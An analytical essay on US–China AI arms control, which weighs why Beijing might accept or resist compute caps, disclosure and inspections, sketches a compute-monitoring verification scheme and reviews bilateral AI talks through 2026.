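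China is already close to an equal in recognised status. Trump and Xi have met three times this year and expect to meet again in December. At their May summit in Beijing, they agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Here "strategic stability" describes the whole relationship, as it does in China's holistic school, so Washington has moved towards Chinese usage. China also leads its own AI organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

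Chinese planners probably care most about computing power, because it affects which models they can train next. Li Bin's account of "technical lagging" suggests that being cut off from a rival's technology would alarm them even if their current models were competitive. If the power-asymmetry explanation is right, chip controls therefore prolong the inferiority that makes China resist agreements. The controls may still be justified. Bessent argues that keeping the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. And if Chinese secrecy comes mainly from strategic culture or regime insecurity, Washington could relax the controls and get little openness in return.

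### What each explanation predicts

The table extends the three explanations from nuclear weapons to AI. The limits in the table are caps on the computing power a developer may use to train one model.

| Explanation | Would China accept limits? | What would China disclose? | Would China accept on-site inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power asymmetry | Yes, if they did not lock in its shortage of chips | Warnings of accidents, but not its chip supply while US controls last | More readily as Chinese chips improve |
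| Strategic culture | Only if they held America back more; it would prefer promises about use | Its intentions, but few figures | Only if it learned more than it revealed |
| Regime insecurity | Possibly, if outsiders could check them without entering China | Safety methods, but nothing about censorship or surveillance | Not at sites the party depends on, whatever the balance |

We could infer little about China's motives from an offer to accept equal ceilings on AI. American developers would reach the ceiling first, so the offer would suit China whether it was weak, held parabellum beliefs, or had rulers who feared outsiders but trusted satellite monitoring.

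Which sites China closed to inspectors would be more informative. Americans would learn almost nothing about China's best models from inspecting a data centre full of old chips that runs a censorship system. If Beijing kept such a place closed but opened its most advanced private laboratories, regime insecurity would explain the choice better than weakness. If it opened the data centre and closed the laboratories, that would suggest it feared exposing a technological weakness.

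Chinese companies are already more open than their American rivals in one respect. They publish the parameters of models as good as any they are known to have, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed ones. This counts against the claim that Chinese culture favours concealment in general, and against the simple idea that the weaker side hides what it has. But the companies also have a commercial motive, because giving a model away can help a developer that is behind win users. Outsiders also cannot tell from the parameters how many chips a company owns or what the army does with its models.

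If China followed the Soviet path, it would not admit inspectors until about 15 years after parity. A delay that long would make an AI agreement useless, since its technical rules could be out of date within a year or two.

### What inspectors would learn

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between monitoring and security to a hypothetical US–China agreement on AI. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it. The agreement would give warning of new models without stopping either country from building them.

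It would work in four steps.

1. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters keep records of chip use that they cannot secretly alter.
2. A technical body that both governments run receives selected records.
3. The body compares them with lists of chips and other evidence, such as power consumption.
4. If something does not match, it asks for limited access to the site.

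Large data centres, like missile silos, are easy to see, but a silo has one purpose, while the same cluster of chips may serve a chatbot, a scientific project and an intelligence agency. Daley takes this distinction from work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who give the hard case of a fermenter that could produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. To find out what a cluster was doing, inspectors might have to examine its workload and network traffic. They could then also learn how fast the country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

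Even summary records could reveal a good deal over time, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also store the records and analyse them later with better AI. Daley describes a loop in which each side restricts access because it fears spying, the restrictions leave doubt about cheating, and the doubt leads domestic critics to demand more access. Better analysis tools can make this worse, because they help an inspector detect secrets as well as violations.

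Unlike a missile's location, which is useful to an enemy that means to attack, a training method is useful at once, in peacetime, to any competitor that wants to catch up. The leader in AI therefore has more to lose if inspections expose such methods, so Washington might refuse inspections that Beijing would accept. China would worry instead that an inventory of its chips could show how it gets round American export controls and help Washington close the gaps. Daley expects export-control authorities to help carry out any agreement, which would strengthen the Chinese suspicion that arms control is a way to hold China back.

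Daley proposes to remedy this with "filterability". The monitoring system would separate proof of compliance from other information, and the inspected country could check what the other side had collected and kept. The idea resembles the factory sensor in the 1987 missile treaty. Recent experiments have reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a state's intelligence services.

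A training threshold would also go out of date. Better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same computation, and some models improve when they reason longer about each answer, without a new training run. A cap on missiles is less prone to this problem, though more accurate warheads did weaken the limits of the 1970s.

### No clear counterpart to a secure second strike

AI has no obvious equivalent of a secure second strike. A country with a good model this year may be unable to defend itself against a much better one next year, so China cannot identify a level of AI at which it would be safe to stop. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, and doubts that there is a similar basis for restraint in an AI race that might produce a lasting monopoly.

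If China lost the AI race, its nuclear weapons would still provide some protection. It could threaten to retaliate against an attack unless American AI helped to find its missiles and submarines, the danger Lieber and Press describe. An American lead in AI could therefore give Beijing a reason to build more warheads.

A simple formula shows why it matters whether a lead would be decisive. Let p be America's chance of winning a lasting lead, and suppose China wins one otherwise. The winner gains S, the loser loses S, and racing costs each side c. The race is then worth

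S(2p − 1) − c to the United States, and S(1 − 2p) − c to China.

An agreement that keeps the two level is worth zero to both. The table uses invented values, with c at 20.

| America's chance of winning (p) | Value of the lead (S) | Race's worth to the United States | Race's worth to China | Who prefers an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | −20 | −20 | Both |
| 70% | 100 | 20 | −60 | China only |
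| 70% | 10 | −16 | −24 | Both |
| 90% | 10 | −12 | −28 | Both |

If a lead in AI brings little advantage, both countries want an agreement even when one is far ahead. If a lead is decisive, they agree only when they are nearly level, because otherwise the country that is ahead refuses. That refusal reverses the usual nuclear pattern, in which the weaker power stays out.

Overconfidence can prevent an agreement between equals. If each government thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a lead worth 100, each expects to gain 20 from racing. Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators already say Washington sought AI talks because it fears Beijing is gaining the upper hand. If Chinese leaders believe this, having models about as good as America's could make them less willing to accept limits.

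### Talks and statements since 2024

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and included no means of verification. China gave up little by making it, since Chinese scholars already agreed with the principle. Li writes in the essay for Brookings that many of them worry that AI could make accidental escalation more likely. The United States then had about seven times as many warheads as China, so China did not need parity to make this kind of promise.

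Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The Trump administration held its first AI dialogue with China in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that the dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations. Washington proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

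Trump and Xi described their aims differently when they met in Washington that week. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Even so, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange could be a first step towards disclosure, though testing methods reveal much less than test results. After the summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge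 of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work.

China has accepted talks, a warning channel and promises about use, but no ceilings, published figures or inspections. This record is consistent with all three explanations. Strategic culture would predict the promises, but they are also the easiest thing for a weak state or an insecure regime to offer. Washington has not publicly offered China a deal with ceilings or inspections, so China has had no public offer of that kind to refuse.

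The incident channel is somewhat more informative, because China has long been reluctant to use similar arrangements for nuclear risks. At the same September summit, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. Power asymmetry could explain why China accepted the AI channel if the gap in AI is small, but it doesn't easily explain the military agreement, because the nuclear gap is still large. Better political relations explain both steps more simply, as does bargaining over trade, since looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* interpreted Xi's talk of strategic stability in May partly as an attempt to prevent new controls.

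The November chip rule will help to test this. If China keeps the AI channel open while Washington tightens the controls, instead of suspending it as it did the nuclear talks in 2024, it probably sees AI accidents as a shared danger and is not using the channel only to bargain for chips. A serious accident at a Chinese laboratory would be a harder test, because officials would have to decide whether to warn Washington before the party had agreed what to tell the public.
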